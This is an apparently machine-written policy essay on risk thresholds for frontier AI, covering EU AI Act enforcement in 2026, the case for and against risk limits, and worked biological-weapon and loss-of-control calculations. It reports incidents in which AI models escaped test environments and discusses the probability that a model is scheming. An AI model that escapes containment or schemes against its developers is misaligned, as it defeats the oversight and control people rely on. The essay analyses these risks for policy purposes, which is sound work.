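California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, also leaves the level to developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose such a risk. The law specifies how severe the harm has to be, but not the probability at which a developer must stop.

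### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Leike once imagined a company losing perhaps a billion dollars for every week it delayed a release. At that rate, paying the fine would be cheaper than waiting a week, so the power to keep a model off the European market is likely to matter more than the fine.

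The AI Office first used its powers in late August, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One covered model security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered their training data and compliance with copyright law.

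In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. It asked how many there had been and which had taken place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She said that requests for information come first, but that the Commission could also open investigations.

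*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that later in November the AI Office briefed an advisory forum on its enforcement work and on trends in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. These accounts describe a regulator gathering facts about what models do and how companies monitor them. None mentions a dispute over how much risk a company may accept.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she thought such warnings might be partly marketing. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but as a policy it would punish companies for being candid. OpenAI published its classification of GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and a company that wanted to avoid trouble in Brussels could choose a milder word. A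 limit on the danger itself, rather than on the company's description of it, would avoid this problem, provided the regulator could assess the danger independently.

### The arguments for stating a limit as a risk

Koessler and colleagues argued for risk thresholds before the EU had finished its code. Their main reason is that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because the public cares about harm and a capability is only an indirect sign of it. A capability threshold may hold back a model that would hurt nobody, because the people who would misuse it have no access or society has good defences. It may also miss a dangerous model whose abilities nobody thought to test.

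Risk thresholds also let companies treat different dangers consistently. Suppose a company's capability thresholds would in practice allow 50 expected deaths a year from cyberattacks but only one from biological weapons. Moving some safety staff from biology to cybersecurity would probably save lives, but the company can't tell unless it measures both dangers in the same unit. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit just by estimating the risks, without setting a limit.

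A limit ties a risk estimate to a decision. A company without a limit can commission a careful risk assessment, read that the danger is 2%, and carry on as planned. If it had set a limit of 1% the year before, it would have to act or explain publicly why it had changed its mind. Choosing the limit before knowing the estimate also guards against motivated reasoning.

Their last argument is that a law requiring particular safeguards might soon be out of date, because AI changes so quickly. A law that limited risk would leave companies free to find better or cheaper safeguards, and give them a reason to look. But it would make the regulator's job harder, because checking that a company's risk is below 1 in 10,000 is much harder than checking that it has installed a monitoring system.

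### The arguments against

The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, especially since the worst outcomes may be ones nobody has thought of. Koessler and colleagues accept this and suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. The incidents of 2026 have provided some of this data. They show that models sometimes get out of test environments, but not how often such an escape would end in catastrophe.

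Another objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and its makers can't foresee or answer for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already face this problem. Someone whose action was one of many causes of an injury is not automatically liable for it, and a regulator could similarly specify which effects count. They think limits on the developer are most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the harm. A model that escapes from its developer's own computers fits this description well.

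Limits may also tempt companies to produce low estimates. One remedy is to divide a risk into stages and ask different people to assess each, so that nobody can easily aim for a particular total. OpenAI researchers have split a biological attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. This makes deliberate manipulation harder, but small biases still add up. If five assessors each put their stage at 80% of its true probability, the combined estimate is

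0.8^5 ≈ 33%

of what it should be. Koessler and colleagues therefore also suggest using outside assessors, and think regulators may have to produce estimates of their own.

Any limit depends on contested values, such as how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. In Jones's results, the acceptable risk ranged from about 2% to over 90% depending on these choices. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these choices, without saying so, every time they release a model. They see the difficulty of making them as a reason to start the discussion early.

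"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" concludes that risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds, which would then drive most decisions, and that no decision should rest on a risk threshold alone. For example, a company whose risk estimate exceeded the threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could then veto the release. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds can play a more direct part in decisions.

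The EU code follows half of this advice. Companies base the decision on capability tiers, but they don't have to derive those tiers from a stated limit on risk. Two companies could therefore set tiers that allow very different amounts of risk, and neither they nor the AI Office would necessarily know.

### From a limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues describe three steps for turning a risk threshold into a capability threshold: setting the limit on risk, modeling how harm could happen, and finding the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. They give no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

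Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance that a group with little scientific training releases a biological weapon. Analysts think 20 such groups try each year. Each has to get through five stages. Without AI, a group has a 50% chance of success at the first stage, 10% at each of the next three and 20% at the last, so its chance of completing all five is

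0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Suppose the AI helps only with the three middle stages, and raises the chance of success at each from 10% to x. The chance of completing all five becomes 0.1 × x^3. If the model has no safeguards and all 20 groups use it, the limit requires

20 × (0.1 × x^3 − 0.0001) ≤ 0.001,

which gives x ≤ 11%. Almost any useful help would break the limit. Now suppose the company adds safeguards that defeat 19 groups out of 20, so that on average one group a year gets the model's help. Then

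1 × (0.1 × x^3 − 0.0001) ≤ 0.001,

and x can be as high as 22%.

The company now has two capability thresholds it can test. It could ask volunteers without scientific training to attempt harmless versions of the three middle stages with the model's help. If their success rate at each stage exceeds 11%, the model needs the safeguards. If it exceeds 22%, those safeguards are no longer enough, and the company must improve them or withhold the model. These thresholds replace the word "significantly" in the companies' usual threshold with numbers that have a reason behind them.

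The numbers are only as accurate as the risk model. If there were 80 groups, the second threshold would fall from 22% to 15%, and if there were only five, it would rise to 34%. A company can measure how well volunteers perform, but intelligence agencies are more likely to know how many groups are trying. Participants raised the same difficulty at a 2025 workshop held by the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the OECD's account, uncertainty about risk modelling has led developers to set their thresholds in very different ways.

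Loss of control is harder still, because the most important input is whether the model would try to escape. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000. If there is a 25% chance that the model is scheming, as Greenblatt guessed for a company making ordinary efforts, then a scheming model's chance of succeeding must be below

0.001 / 0.25 = 0.4%.

A company that estimated the chance of scheming at 1% could allow a success rate of up to 10%, so it could build a much more capable model under the same limit. A regulator that set the limit but let each company choose its own estimate would give up most of its control over the result.

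### Who should decide

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits. Most of the people exposed to the risk are neither customers nor shareholders of the company that gains from taking it. A government is at least answerable to some of those people. According to the OECD's account, numbers can hide the fact that "how safe is safe enough?" is a question about values. Participants wanted civil society and the public to have a continuing role in answering it.

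There is precedent for this. The NRC consulted the public on its safety goals, and HSE published its limits so that people could dispute them. But regulators disagree about what level to set. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that different authorities set for accidents killing 1,000 people. A British body treated a yearly probability of 1 in a million as acceptable for transporting dangerous substances, while a Swiss one treated anything above 1 in a billion as unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. A yearly risk of 1 in 10 million would be acceptable under the first standard and 100 times too high under the second. The activities differ, but it is hard to believe that they differ enough to explain this gap. Leaving the decision to regulators makes it more legitimate, but the right level is still not obvious.

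Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Others looked at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. A few weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery. But they think regulators may still have to attempt a similar calculation, since no other industry offers comparable benefits.

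Public opinion could help set the limit, but only if people are asked how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. The Future of Life Institute's American poll found strong support for waiting until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. To set a limit, a regulator would also need to know whether people would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in return for a cure for cancer, and whether their answer would change if the chance were 1 in 100.

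The main case against letting regulators set the level is that they understand the models far less well than developers do. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter shared this worry. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody at the Office had the job of following frontier AI development. The Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers, which suggests the experts were right to worry.

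This objection applies mostly to checking whether a company meets a limit, not to choosing the limit. An official who couldn't tell whether a model's risk was 0.1% or 5% could still decide, on the public's behalf, that 5% is too much. Some technical knowledge helps in choosing well, as when HSE adopted a stricter benchmark for new nuclear stations partly because engineers could meet it. But companies can supply that knowledge without making the decision. Ignorance does more harm in checking, because a regulator that can't question a company's estimate has to accept it, and the limit then has little effect.

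A harder problem is that every regulator answers to one country or region, but a catastrophe would not stop at its borders. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit for AI may have to count harm anywhere in the world. The EU's duties apply to providers of models on the European market. A developer elsewhere that used its most dangerous model only for its own research might never have to justify the risk to EU regulators, although Europeans would be just as exposed if the model escaped.
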